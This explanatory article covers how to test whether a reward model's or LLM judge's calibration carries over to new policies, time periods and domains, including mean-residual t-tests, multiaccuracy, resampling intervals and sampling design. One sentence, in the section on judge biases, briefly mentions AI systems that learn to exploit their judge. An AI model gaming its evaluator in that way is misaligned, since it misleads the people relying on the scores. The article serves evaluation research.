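# Testing Whether a Calibrated Reward Model Holds Across Policies, Time Periods and Domains

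## What is a calibrated reward model, and why might its calibration fail elsewhere?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system. Developers use these scores to train and compare language models. A reward model can be a network trained only for scoring or a general-purpose large language model (LLM) instructed to act as a judge. Scores are easy to produce, but the outcomes people care about, such as whether a customer's problem was solved or whether a program passes its tests, are much harder to measure. A common compromise is to measure the outcome on a small sample, learn from that sample how scores translate into outcomes, and apply this translation, called the calibration, to everything else. Because the calibration is learned from one system's responses at one time, it may give wrong answers for another system, a later month or another subject. Checking whether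 it does requires some new outcome measurements and basic statistics.

### From scores to predicted labels

Suppose an online shop has an AI support assistant. An LLM judge gives every reply a score, S, from 0 to 100. Human raters grade a random sample of 500 replies from 0 to 1 for how well each one solved the customer's problem. That grade is the oracle label, Y, the trusted but expensive measurement that the score should predict. Despite the name, oracle labels can be wrong, because raters make mistakes, and a rule fitted to poor labels reproduces their faults. The labels can also come from a model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which set out the method for LLM evaluation, used GPT-5 for its oracle labels and GPT-4.1 nano, at about a sixteenth of the price, for its scores.

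The assistant is a policy, which means a model together with its prompt and settings. New instructions make a new policy even if the model stays the same. The base policy is the one whose labelled replies are used to calibrate the reward model. Suppose the shop's base policy is told to answer briefly.

Calibrating means fitting a function f that takes the score, and perhaps other features X such as the length of the reply, and returns a predicted label, f(S, X). A standard way to fit it from the score alone is isotonic regression. Among all rules that never decrease as the score rises, it picks the one with the smallest total squared error against the labels. The computation is simple. Sort the replies by score; wherever the labels fall as the score rises, merge the neighbours and give them their average; repeat until nothing falls. With six invented replies:

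| Judge score S | Rater's label Y | Prediction f(S) | Residual Y − f(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The last column holds the residuals. A residual is the oracle label minus the calibrated prediction for the same reply, so a negative residual means the prediction was too high. The residuals here sum to zero, as they always will on the sample used to fit f, because each prediction is an average of the labels it replaces. This would be true even if the judge assigned scores at random. The average residual on the fitting sample is therefore no evidence that f works. Checking f requires audit labels, which are oracle labels that were not used to fit it.

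Landesberg and Narayan recommend a two-stage version that also uses a feature such as response length. The first stage fits a smooth curve that predicts the label from score and length together. The second ranks the replies by that prediction and runs isotonic regression on the ranks. The final prediction never decreases as the first-stage prediction rises, but it can fall as the raw score rises. For example, a rambling reply with a score of 85 may end up below a crisp one with 80. In their benchmark of five policies answering 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, adding length raised the share of policy pairs ranked in the right order from 91.8% to 94.4%, but the typical error in the estimated averages grew slightly, from 0.022 to 0.026 on a scale of 0 to 1.

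### Why f can fail on the same questions

Now the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions to ask for thorough, friendly replies. The customers' questions, the judge and the raters stay the same, but f may no longer be correct.

For example, a judge might be too generous to long replies, so that among replies it scores 80, short ones have an average label of 0.70 and long ones only 0.50. Under the base policy, 90% of these replies are short, so the fitted rule predicts f(80) = 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68. Under the new policy, 80% are long, and the true average is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.54. The rule still predicts 0.68, so the mean residual is −0.14 and the rule overestimates the new policy's quality at this score. Including length in f fixes this, because the rule then predicts 0.70 for short replies and 0.50 for long ones. The error returns if the policies differ in another feature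 that influences the judge and is missing from f.

LLM judges differ in how much formatting and length affect their verdicts. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and one in plain prose, so an unbiased judge would call a tie. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown may be easier to read, but two human annotators who went through 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of them. On length, Llama favored longer answers (+0.44) and Claude slightly favored shorter ones (−0.12). These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and pairwise verdicts don't show how many points a bullet list adds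 to a score. Still, the results suggest that a length correction learned for one judge could make another judge worse.

A reward model's calibration can also depend on who wrote the answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats every such bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of responses. For example, it describes judges that are overconfident in answers from their own model family. These failures can happen without anyone gaming the judge. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies how calibration carries over from one task to another, separates such failures from the better-known case where a system learns to exploit its judge.

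Calibration can also fail without any style bias, though this is less obvious. Suppose the judge only answers "good" or "bad" and is right 80% of the time on good and bad replies alike, whoever wrote them. Half of the base policy's replies are good, so f learns that a "good" verdict means an 80% chance of a good reply and a "bad" verdict a 20% chance. Now suppose 80% of a new policy's replies are good. The judge calls 68% of them good, so the average prediction is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 ≈ 0.61, well below the true 0.80. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but a "bad" verdict is more often a mistake when more of the replies are good. This kind of calibration therefore pulls the estimate for every policy towards the base policy's quality, and more strongly when the judge is noisier. Landesberg and Narayan saw this effect when they varied the share of good cases in the calibration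 set while leaving the test set at about 51%. Their estimates were 0.14 too low with 30% good cases in the calibration set and 0.14 too high with 70%.

### Other things that change

A change of policy is easy to confuse with a change in the questions. In December the shop's customers may ask mostly about late parcels and hardly at all about setting up a device. If a reply with a score of 80 is worth the same on both subjects, f needs no repair. It does need repair if the judge scores replies about parcels more leniently, say because it can't look up where the parcels are. Knowing whether the questions have changed is therefore not enough to tell whether the calibration still holds.

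A new version of the judge differs from a new policy because it changes the score for the same reply. It is also easier to correct for. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that with correct-or-incorrect labels, a team can rerun the new judge on the responses it has already labelled, with no further human work. This doesn't work for a new policy, because no rater has seen its replies. Fiedler's main warning is about new policies, where sharing a calibration between two models can even reverse the verdict on which is better.

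Calibration can also fail for scores outside the labelled range. The highest score in the table above is 90, and isotonic regression is flat beyond its last data point, so a reply with a score of 98 also gets 0.85. The correct value might be 0.95, or 0.60 if the new policy has learned a style that only the judge rates highly. Landesberg and Narayan treat more than 5% of scores out of range as a warning sign. The shop can check for that without paying raters, but it needs labels to detect a change in the value a score of 80 should map to, because the scores alone don't reveal it.

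Any of these causes can arise over time, often several together. The questions may change, the judge may be updated without notice, and raters may become stricter. Landesberg and Narayan list drift among the ways calibration fails, though their benchmark compares policies, not time periods.

### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers faced this problem decades earlier with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, as tumour size may stand in for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. According to Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, its key criterion is that the surrogate should capture all of the true outcome's dependence on the treatment, so that once you know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received tells you nothing more about the outcome. For the shop,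 this means that once you know the judge's score, knowing which policy wrote the reply should tell you nothing more about its label. This is demanding, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard cautionary example of how suppressing a predictor of death can fail to prevent death. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress those beats. *Reactive oxygen species-targeted therapeutic interventions for atrial fibrillation* gives this as the rationale for the trial, which enrolled 1,498 patients and stopped early, after an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, total mortality was 2.5 times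 as high on the drugs as on placebo.

Economists began using surrogates because some outcomes, such as lifetime earnings, arrive decades after a policy decision. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; working paper 2019) combines two datasets. One comes from an experiment and records treatment and short-term results, but not the long-term outcome. The other records short-term results and the long-term outcome, but not treatment. The surrogate index, which is the same thing as f, is the expected long-term outcome given the short-term results and background characteristics. The paper fits it on the second dataset and applies it to the first.

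The method relies on Prentice's criterion and on comparability, the paper's assumption that the link between short-term results and the long-term outcome is the same in both datasets. Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. Even if clicks predicted purchases for informative adverts, an index built on clicks alone will overrate a clickbait advert that attracts clicks but sells nothing. They also prove that their assumptions, taken together, have no testable implications in this setup, because no dataset contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

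In LLM evaluation, a small sample of labels can contradict the assumption that the economists had to make. The labels are missing only because they cost money, and the shop can pay raters to grade replies from the new policy next week. Causal Judge Evaluation, by Landesberg and Narayan, therefore keeps the surrogate index but sets aside part of the labelling budget for each new policy or period. It uses those labels to check whether the mean residual there is zero, a condition known as mean transport.

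### The vocabulary of a test

Suppose the shop collects 100 audit labels on replies from its new policy, and their average residual is −0.06. Either f overrates the new policy, or these 100 replies are unrepresentative by chance.

The null hypothesis is the claim being tested, usually that some effect is exactly zero. For the shop, it is that the mean residual over all the new policy's replies is zero. The standard error measures how much an average typically varies between random samples. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean of 100 residuals is 0.25 / √100 = 0.025, and four times as many labels would halve it. The observed mean residual of −0.06 is 2.4 standard errors below zero.

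The p-value turns that distance into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. For the shop it is about 0.016. Testers fix a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. With a cut-off of 0.05, a false rejection (rejecting a null hypothesis that is true) happens in about 5% of the tests where the null and the other assumptions hold.

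A test's power is the probability, calculated before the data are collected, that it will reject the null hypothesis if the true value is a specific alternative. If the shop's true mean residual were −0.05, a test with a sample of 100 would have a power of about one half, meaning it would miss the error about half the time.

A 95% confidence interval contains every value that the test would not reject at the 0.05 cut-off. The shop's interval runs from about −0.11 to −0.01. If the assumptions hold, 95% of such intervals contain the true value in repeated use. The interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows that the overrating could be trivial or a tenth of the whole scale.

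*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that people repeatedly misread these quantities, even when they have advanced statistical training. The most common errors include taking the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The shop's p-value of 0.016 only describes how surprising the data would be if the null hypothesis were true. A large p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising under the null hypothesis, and they may be just as unsurprising under many other hypotheses.

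Greenland and colleagues point out that a small p-value is not enough to identify which assumption failed. This matters a good deal for audits. If the raters had graded only conversations that ended in a complaint, the mean residual could be well below zero, and the p-value tiny, even if f were calibrated.

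## What does a zero mean residual in every group claim?

The shop in the example had one new policy and therefore one null hypothesis. A company that runs several assistants for a year has many, each about one group of responses. For a group g, the null hypothesis is

H₀,g: E[Y − f(S, X) | g] = 0.

The expression E[… | g] means the average over all responses in the group, most of which nobody has labelled. The function f stays as the team fitted it to the base policy. The joint null is the claim that H₀,g is true for every group on a list, so one group with a nonzero mean residual makes it false. If 19 of 20 equally large groups have a mean residual of zero and the last has −0.15, the joint null is false, even though the mean residual over all responses is only −0.0075.

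The null hypothesis can hold even when groups differ greatly in quality. If a new policy's average label and average prediction are both 0.20 below the base policy's, the mean residual is still zero. The null can also hold when the predictions are useless. A function that predicts 0.60 for every reply satisfies it in any group whose average label is 0.60. The null concerns only the label the team chose to collect. Whether that label reflects what people really want is a separate assumption, which Landesberg and Narayan leave to whoever governs the evaluation.

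### The error in a reported average

The mean residual matters because of a simple identity. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages, so

E[Y | g] − E[f(S, X) | g] = E[Y − f(S, X) | g].

The left side is the group's true average minus its predicted average, which is the shop's error if it reports the average prediction as the policy's quality. The right side is the mean residual. If the average prediction for the new policy is 0.74 and the mean residual is −0.06, the true average is 0.68. Landesberg and Narayan state this as a proposition, which needs no assumptions about the judge, the shape of f or how the policies differ. Mean transport therefore holds exactly when the reported average is correct.

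### Where a nonzero mean comes from

A mean residual can differ from zero because the relation between scores and labels has changed, or because f never matched that relation in the first place. To separate the two, let μ_g(S, X) be the average label in group g among replies with a given score and features, and let μ₀(S, X) be the same average for the base policy. Replacing each label in the group by μ_g leaves the group's average unchanged. Adding and subtracting μ₀ then gives

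E[Y − f | g] = E[μ_g − μ₀ | g] + E[μ₀ − f | g],

where every function takes the reply's own score and features. The first term on the right is the changed relation and the second is the fitting error.

In the earlier example, replies with a score of 80 had an average label of 0.68 under the base policy and 0.54 under the new one. Suppose the shop's 500 labels gave f(80) = 0.70. The mean residual at that score is then 0.54 − 0.70 = −0.16, of which −0.14 comes from the changed relation and −0.02 from fitting error. More labels from the base policy would shrink the fitting error but would not change the −0.14.

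Landesberg and Narayan point out that the fitting error vanishes as the calibration sample grows, so with enough labels a failed test means the relation has changed. This holds only if f can take the shape of the true relation. Suppose half the base policy's replies score 85 and half score 95, with average labels of 0.80 and 0.70. An isotonic regression curve can't fall as the score rises, so it predicts 0.75 for both groups, however many labels are used to fit it. The errors cancel for the base policy, but a new policy whose replies all score 95, still with an average label of 0.70, has a mean residual of −0.05. With enough labels, the test would reject the null hypothesis even though the relation hasn't changed.

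The split also depends on which features f uses. The −0.14 above disappears if f includes length, so a "changed relation" does not prove that the judge behaves differently.

### Stronger and weaker conditions

Mean transport is much less demanding than Prentice's criterion (full surrogacy in the table below). The table also includes two other conditions for comparison. Its rows run from the strongest condition to the weakest, and each example meets the condition in its own row but not the one above.

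| Condition | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full surrogacy | Among replies with the same score and features, labels have the same distribution in every group | – |
| Correct at every prediction | In each group, replies with a prediction of v have an average label of v | Where f predicts 0.70, all the base policy's labels are 0.70, while half of the new policy's are 0.40 and half are 1.00 |
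| Correct mean in every group | Each group's mean residual is zero | In one group, residuals average +0.10 where f predicts 0.50 and −0.10 where it predicts 0.80, in equal numbers |
| Correct mean overall | The mean residual over all groups together is zero | Two equally large groups have mean residuals of +0.05 and −0.05 |

Each condition implies the next, but two of the steps require an extra assumption. Full surrogacy makes the predictions correct only if f has no fitting error, and the group means determine the overall mean only if the groups together cover all the responses.

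Research on algorithmic fairness calls the third condition multiaccuracy. The idea comes from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which deals with predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The paper calls a predictor "accurate in expectation" on a set of people if its average prediction is within a tolerance α of the average true probability, and it extends this to every set in a large collection of sets that may overlap. Its main proposal, multicalibration, is stronger and corresponds to the second row of the table, again up to a tolerance.

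Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed the weaker condition. As motivation they cite a study of three commercial face-recognition systems that were about 90% accurate at identifying gender, but whose accuracy differed by as much as 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Their definition requires

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

for every function c in some class. Let c be 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, include the negative of each such function, and set α to zero. The result is the joint null.

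When α is positive, a small group can still have a large mean residual, because the average runs over the whole population and the group contributes little to it. If a group makes up 5% of responses, α = 0.01 allows its mean residual to be as large as 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging within each group.

In the fairness setting, Kim and colleagues assume that the labelled sample represents all the important groups, and they use it to correct the predictor. The shop's setting differs because its new policy had not written anything when the shop fitted f. Even a carefully chosen original sample could not have guaranteed a zero mean residual for that policy.

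### Errors that cancel

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of how weak a condition on the mean can be. Everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and the predictor assigns a probability of 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. The average prediction is correct even though each individual prediction is off by 0.5.

A milder version could easily happen to the shop. Suppose f is too low by 0.10 for short replies and too high by 0.10 for long ones, so the residuals average +0.10 and −0.10. If half the replies are long, the group's mean residual is zero and the null hypothesis is true. Now an edit to the prompt makes 80% of the replies long. The mean residual becomes

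0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.06.

The judge and the quality of a short or long reply at each score are the same; only the mix of replies has changed. A zero mean residual therefore holds for the group's mix and may not hold if that mix changes.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the mean residual within score bands when a team needs more than a correct average. They propose deciles, ten bands that each hold a tenth of the replies. Each band is then a smaller group with its own null hypothesis. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* gives an example where this check finds errors that the overall mean misses. A judge gives answers a probability of being correct of either 1/4 or 3/4, equally often, and f leaves these values unchanged. The probabilities are right on the original task but reversed on the new one, where answers scored 3/4 are correct a quarter of the time and answers scored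 1/4 are correct three quarters of the time. The overall mean residual on the new task is zero, but the two score bands have mean residuals of −0.5 and +0.5.

Score bands might not help the shop, though. If short and long replies are equally common at every score, the +0.10 for short replies and the −0.10 for long ones cancel within each band too. The shop would have to split by length or, equivalently, multiply each residual by +1 for a short reply and −1 for a long one and then average, which gives 0.10 instead of zero. (This is the multiaccuracy condition with a different c, apart from the sign of the residual.) Whatever bands the shop uses, residuals can still cancel along a feature that nobody thought to check.

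Using more bands also leaves fewer labels in each. If 100 audit labels are divided evenly among ten bands, each band has ten, and with a standard deviation of 0.25 the standard error of the mean residual rises from 0.025 to about 0.08. With 100 labels, two or three bands are more realistic.

### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Calibration error measures how far the predictions are from the truth without letting errors cancel. Let Q = f(S, X) be the prediction, and let η(Q) be the average label in the group among replies with that prediction. The calibration error is E|η(Q) − Q|, the average size of the gap. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that it is never smaller than the absolute mean residual:

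E|η(Q) − Q| ≥ |E[Y − Q]|.

The proof takes two steps. First, averaging the labels at each prediction and then across predictions gives the same result as averaging all the labels at once, so E[Y − Q] = E[η(Q) − Q]. Second, the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values, because taking absolute values first stops positive and negative terms from offsetting each other. The two sides are equal when the predictions never err in opposite directions.

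If the new policy's true mean residual is −0.06, its calibration error is at least 0.06. But a mean residual of zero puts no upper limit on the calibration error. With the reversed scores, for example, the mean residual is zero and the calibration error is 0.5.

A nonzero mean residual proves that f is miscalibrated in the group, but a zero mean residual does not prove that f is calibrated there, even if every reply has a label. With only a sample, the test may also have missed an error. The paper says of its own one-sided test, "Non-rejection is not approval." Positive evidence that the mean residual is small requires an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the residual is too large, and a group without labels cannot be tested at all.

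### Levels and rankings

Often the shop wants to know only which of two policies is better, and doesn't care whether the winner's true average is 0.68 or 0.74. Write m_A and m_B for the mean residuals of policies A and B. Subtracting one policy's identity from the other's gives

true difference = predicted difference + (m_A − m_B).

If f overrates both policies by 0.10, the difference between their average predictions is still correct, even though each average is too high. But suppose A has an average prediction of 0.74 and a mean residual of −0.06, while B has an average prediction of 0.70 and a mean residual of zero. A's predicted average is 0.04 higher than B's, but its actual average is 0.68, which is 0.02 lower than B's.

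A judge that ranks individual answers well can still rank policies wrongly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* notes that a strictly increasing calibration function never changes the order of answers within a domain, so a judge can order answers well there while its probabilities are badly off. Comparing policies means comparing average scores, and each average is off by its own mean residual.

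Landesberg and Narayan give somewhat inconsistent advice on when to audit. Their practical rules allow a team to defer the audit for exploratory work or when it only needs a ranking. But they also warn that bias that differs between policies can reverse a ranking, and they recommend an audit when the policies are close. Their two experiments suggest that the warning deserves more weight than the rule.

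In the Chatbot Arena benchmark, one policy was instructed to confuse and mislead the user. Its mean residual was −0.31, yet the predictions still ranked it last. The paper gives its corrected value as about 0.48, against roughly 0.75 for the others. These figures are inconsistent, because a corrected value of 0.48 implies a prediction of 0.79, which would have ranked the policy first. Probably 0.48 is the prediction and the true value is about 0.17. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample from the benchmark and found that this policy's oracle labels averaged 0.645 below the base policy's on 20 shared prompts. Since labels can't exceed 1, the policy's average on those prompts was at most 0.355, well below 0.48. On this reading, the policy was correctly ranked last despite the large error because the true gap was close to 0.6.

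The other experiment used 257 programming problems, with unit tests as the oracle. GPT-4o, the base policy, passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 80.9%. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, and the mean residual on its own code was −0.065. Adding 0.065 to its true pass rate gives an average prediction of about 87.4%, the same as the base policy's. Ranking the two models by their predictions would have shown them as equal, despite a true gap of 6.5 percentage points. This error was about a fifth the size of the one in the Arena benchmark, but it distorted the ranking far more.

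The programming case also shows why comparisons with the base policy are especially vulnerable to error. The fitting procedure makes the base policy's own mean residual close to zero, so it can't offset the other policy's mean residual, and essentially all of that error remains in the comparison. The shop makes this comparison whenever it checks whether a new version is better than the current one. Deferring the audit is reasonable when the predicted gap is much larger than any difference in mean residuals that the team would expect from earlier audits of similar policies, but not when the predicted gap is small.

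Sood proposes estimating a win rate instead of average levels, arguing that LLM judges are better at comparing replies than at measuring their quality. The win rate is the share of prompts on which A's reply beats B's, with ties counted as half. Of 480 labelled replies in the public sample, 61% had a judge score of exactly 0.85. When two replies had different scores, the judge and the oracle agreed on which was better 73.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 84.6% when the base policy and another policy answered the same prompt and the judge's scores weren't tied, but that figure rests on 26 pairs. The judge was right on all 18 pairs that involved the misleading policy and on four of the other eight. Eight pairs prove very little, though they fit the pattern of rankings becoming less reliable as the gap between replies narrows.

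A win rate ignores the size of each difference, so a policy can win most comparisons and still have a lower average. For example, a policy that is better by 0.05 on 60% of prompts and worse by 0.30 on the rest has an average that is 0.09 lower. A win rate also needs its own calibration function, which turns the difference between two judge scores into a probability of winning. Sood warns that this relation also has to carry over to new settings. The null hypothesis keeps its form, with the result of a comparison in place of Y.

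## How is the test carried out in one group?

Testing one group takes a random sample of its responses, oracle labels for that sample and a t-test. Suppose the shop launches another version of its assistant and can afford 80 labels for it. The procedure is:

1. Freeze the judge, its rubric and f. Record the judge's exact model version and settings, because a silent update would change the scores that go into f. Fix the cut-off and the number of labels at this point too.
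2. Draw 80 replies at random from a complete list of the new version's replies, including awkward ones that broke off halfway.
3. Have raters grade the 80 replies under the same instructions as before, without showing them the judge's score. Raters who see the score may drift towards it, which shrinks the residuals.
4. Compute the residual of each reply, εᵢ = Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ, Xᵢ).
5. Compute the mean residual ε̄, the standard deviation s of the residuals, the standard error s/√n and the statistic t = ε̄ / (s/√n).
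6. Report ε̄ as the estimated bias, together with its confidence interval and the p-value.

Suppose the mean residual is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√80 ≈ 0.0224, so t = −2.24. If the null hypothesis is true, t approximately follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 = 79 degrees of freedom, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The p-value is about 0.03, and the 95% interval is −0.05 ± 1.99 × 0.0224, or roughly −0.09 to −0.01. With a cut-off of 0.05, the shop rejects the null hypothesis and reports that f overrates the new version by about 0.05. A shop that tests many groups needs a stricter cut-off.

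Landesberg and Narayan prescribe this one-sample t-test, with 50 to 200 labels per policy, and want teams to report the size and direction of the bias when a policy fails. The interval is just as useful when a policy passes. In a sample output they published with an early version of their software, 48 labels give a mean residual of +0.007 and the policy passes, but the interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which is wide enough to include an error as large as the one the shop just found.

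### Why the audit needs its own labels

The shop must not use the 80 audit labels to fit f. If it fitted f to them alone, t would be zero, because isotonic residuals always average zero on the fitting data. Mixing the audit labels into a larger fitting sample still hides part or all of the error. Suppose the new version's labels are 0.05 lower than the base policy's at every score, and both policies have the same spread of scores. Fitting f to the 500 old labels and the 80 new ones together lowers the curve by 0.05 × 80/580 ≈ 0.007, so the new version's mean residual shrinks from −0.05 to −0.043. If the new version's scores are instead all higher than the base policy's, and the curve still rises from one set to the other, isotonic regression fits each set separately and each set's residuals average zero.

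Cross-fitting doesn't solve this problem. It splits the labels into folds and predicts each fold from a curve fitted to the others, which helps prevent overfitting. But a fold with unusually high labels gets predictions that are too low, the other folds get predictions that are too high, and the errors still average close to zero over all folds. In the simplest case, where f is the average label and the folds are equally large, the average error is exactly zero.

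After a failed audit, the shop can use the 80 labels to refit f, but it then needs fresh labels to test the new f.

### The uncertainty in f itself

The standard error of 0.0224 accounts for chance in the choice of the 80 audit replies, but not in the choice of the 500 fitting replies. A different 500 would have given a slightly different curve. Whether this matters depends on what the shop wants to know.

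The t-test above treats f as a fixed rule, which is enough if the shop wants to know whether the averages it gets from this f are correct. To find out whether the relation between scores and labels has changed, the shop also has to allow for the possibility that some of the −0.05 is error from fitting f, which was there before the new version.

Suppose the standard error from fitting f is 0.015. The audit labels are independent of the fitting labels, so the variances add, and the total standard error is √(0.0224² + 0.015²) ≈ 0.027. Now t is about −1.86, the p-value is about 0.07, and the interval runs from −0.10 to just above zero. The shop has fairly good evidence that its f overrates the new version, but weaker evidence that the relation has changed. Landesberg and Narayan recommend including the calibration uncertainty and don't distinguish between these two claims. Their advice makes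 the test too cautious for a team that only cares about the f it is using.

One way to estimate the calibration standard error is the jackknife. The shop divides its 500 fitting labels into five folds, refits f five times with a different fold left out each time, and recalculates the mean residual of the 80 audit replies under each refit. Suppose the results are −0.061, −0.055, −0.049, −0.046 and −0.039. With K folds, results dₖ and their average d̄, the variance estimate is

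(K − 1)/K × Σ (dₖ − d̄)².

Here that is 0.8 × 0.000284 ≈ 0.000227, and its square root is 0.015. The formula sums the squared deviations instead of averaging them because any two refits share most of their data, so they differ less than curves from separate samples would.

The bootstrap simulates repeating the whole study. The shop draws 500 replies from its fitting sample and 80 from its audit sample, with replacement, so some replies appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits f and recalculates the mean residual. It repeats these steps about 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the two samples share prompts, the shop should draw prompts instead of individual replies and keep every reply to each prompt drawn. An unusually hard set of prompts can lower the labels in both samples. The two errors then partly cancel, so adding their variances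 overstates the uncertainty.

### How the interval methods compared

Landesberg and Narayan tested three kinds of 95% interval on their Chatbot Arena benchmark. The intervals estimated a policy's average quality from 250 to 2,500 responses, not the mean residual in an audit. The table gives their coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value. Each figure is based on 600 runs.

| Share of responses with labels | Clustered errors alone | With jackknife | Bootstrap with bias correction |
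|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 42% | 84% | 97% |
| 50% | 56% | 87% | 97% |

Clustered standard errors allow for dependence between responses to the same prompt but treat f as exact. With 5% of responses labelled, the actual errors were about nine times as large as these standard errors implied. The jackknife corrects most of this understatement, but it measures variance and does not correct any bias. The bootstrap intervals were centred on a different estimate, which adds the average cross-fitted residual of the labelled responses to the average prediction, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement is due to the bootstrap.

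This problem affects an audit much less. In the benchmark, with 1,000 responses and 5% of them labelled, calibration uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance. In the shop's audit it makes up 0.015²/0.027², or about 31%, because the 80 audit labels add noise of their own. If the shop ignored calibration uncertainty when testing whether the relation had changed, its 95% interval would have a coverage of about 90%, which is too low but far better than 22%.

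The bootstrap is no longer the default in *CJE*, the software library that accompanies the paper. According to its documentation, the default intervals now come from a formula that includes the uncertainty of fitting f. In a corrected rerun of the benchmark, their coverage was 93.9%, or 95.6% when f also used response length.

### Which replies get labels

The shop may want to label more of the low-scoring replies, where it suspects trouble. This is legitimate if it knows each reply's probability of selection, pᵢ, and weights each residual by 1/pᵢ:

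ε̄ = Σ (εᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (1/pᵢ).

Suppose 200 of the new version's 1,000 replies have low scores. The shop labels 40 of those (p = 0.20) and 40 of the other 800 (p = 0.05), and finds mean residuals of −0.15 and −0.02. The plain average of −0.085 is wrong for the group because it counts the low-scoring replies as half of the total. Weighting each label by 1/p, which is 5 for the low-scoring replies and 20 for the others, gives a mean of −0.046.

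Oversampling low-scoring replies gives more detail about them but can make the weighted mean less precise. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.20 in both parts, the weighted mean has a standard error of about 0.026, compared with 0.023 for a simple random sample of 80. Oversampling reduces the standard error only if residuals vary more in the oversampled part than in the other.

The same weights apply when the labels used for fitting come from an archive that kept some kinds of cases more often than others. In *CJE*'s example, the archive kept 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, so each positive gets a weight of 1.25 and each negative a weight of 5. But weighting can't correct for replies that had no chance of being selected. For example, if the raters read only English, the audit doesn't cover replies in other languages.

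The calculation does not work when the selection probabilities are unknown, as with ratings that customers volunteer. Suppose f is right on average for the new version, with residuals of +0.10 for half the replies and −0.10 for the other half. Customers who got a worse reply than predicted are twice as likely to leave a rating. Two thirds of the ratings then have a residual of −0.10, and the mean is −0.033. With 2,000 ratings, this is almost 16 standard errors below zero, although the true mean residual is zero. More ratings would only make the false alarm look more certain. If delighted customers are more likely to rate, the same selection effect can hide the fact that f overrates the replies.

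Hand-picked replies have the same defect. An employee who looks for instructive cases will tend to find the ones the judge got wrong. The *CJE* documentation warns that such labels can reverse a comparison between policies, and the software can't detect it. A random sample can also stop being random if raters skip replies that are tedious to grade, so the shop should count the missing labels and find out why they are missing.

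### Several replies to one prompt

The standard error s/√n assumes that the residuals are independent. Suppose the 80 labels cover four replies to each of 20 prompts. A prompt that misleads the judge on one reply will probably mislead it on all four, so the 80 residuals contain less information than 80 independent ones.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed this loss as a design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the average number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between residuals from the same prompt. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so the 80 labels give as much information as 32 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.022 to 0.035, t shrinks to −1.41, and the p-value, now with 19 degrees of freedom, is about 0.17. If each label costs the same, the shop would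 do better to label one reply to each of 80 prompts.

The shop doesn't need to know ρ. It can average the residuals within each prompt and run the t-test on the 20 averages. If the prompts have different numbers of replies, it can use clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for related questions. To calculate the standard error, the shop subtracts the overall mean from every residual, adds up the results within each prompt, squares these sums, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. When deviations within a prompt go in the same direction, they add up before being squared, which makes the standard error larger. A bootstrap also has to keep each cluster together. For example, *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples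 all the answers to a question as a group.

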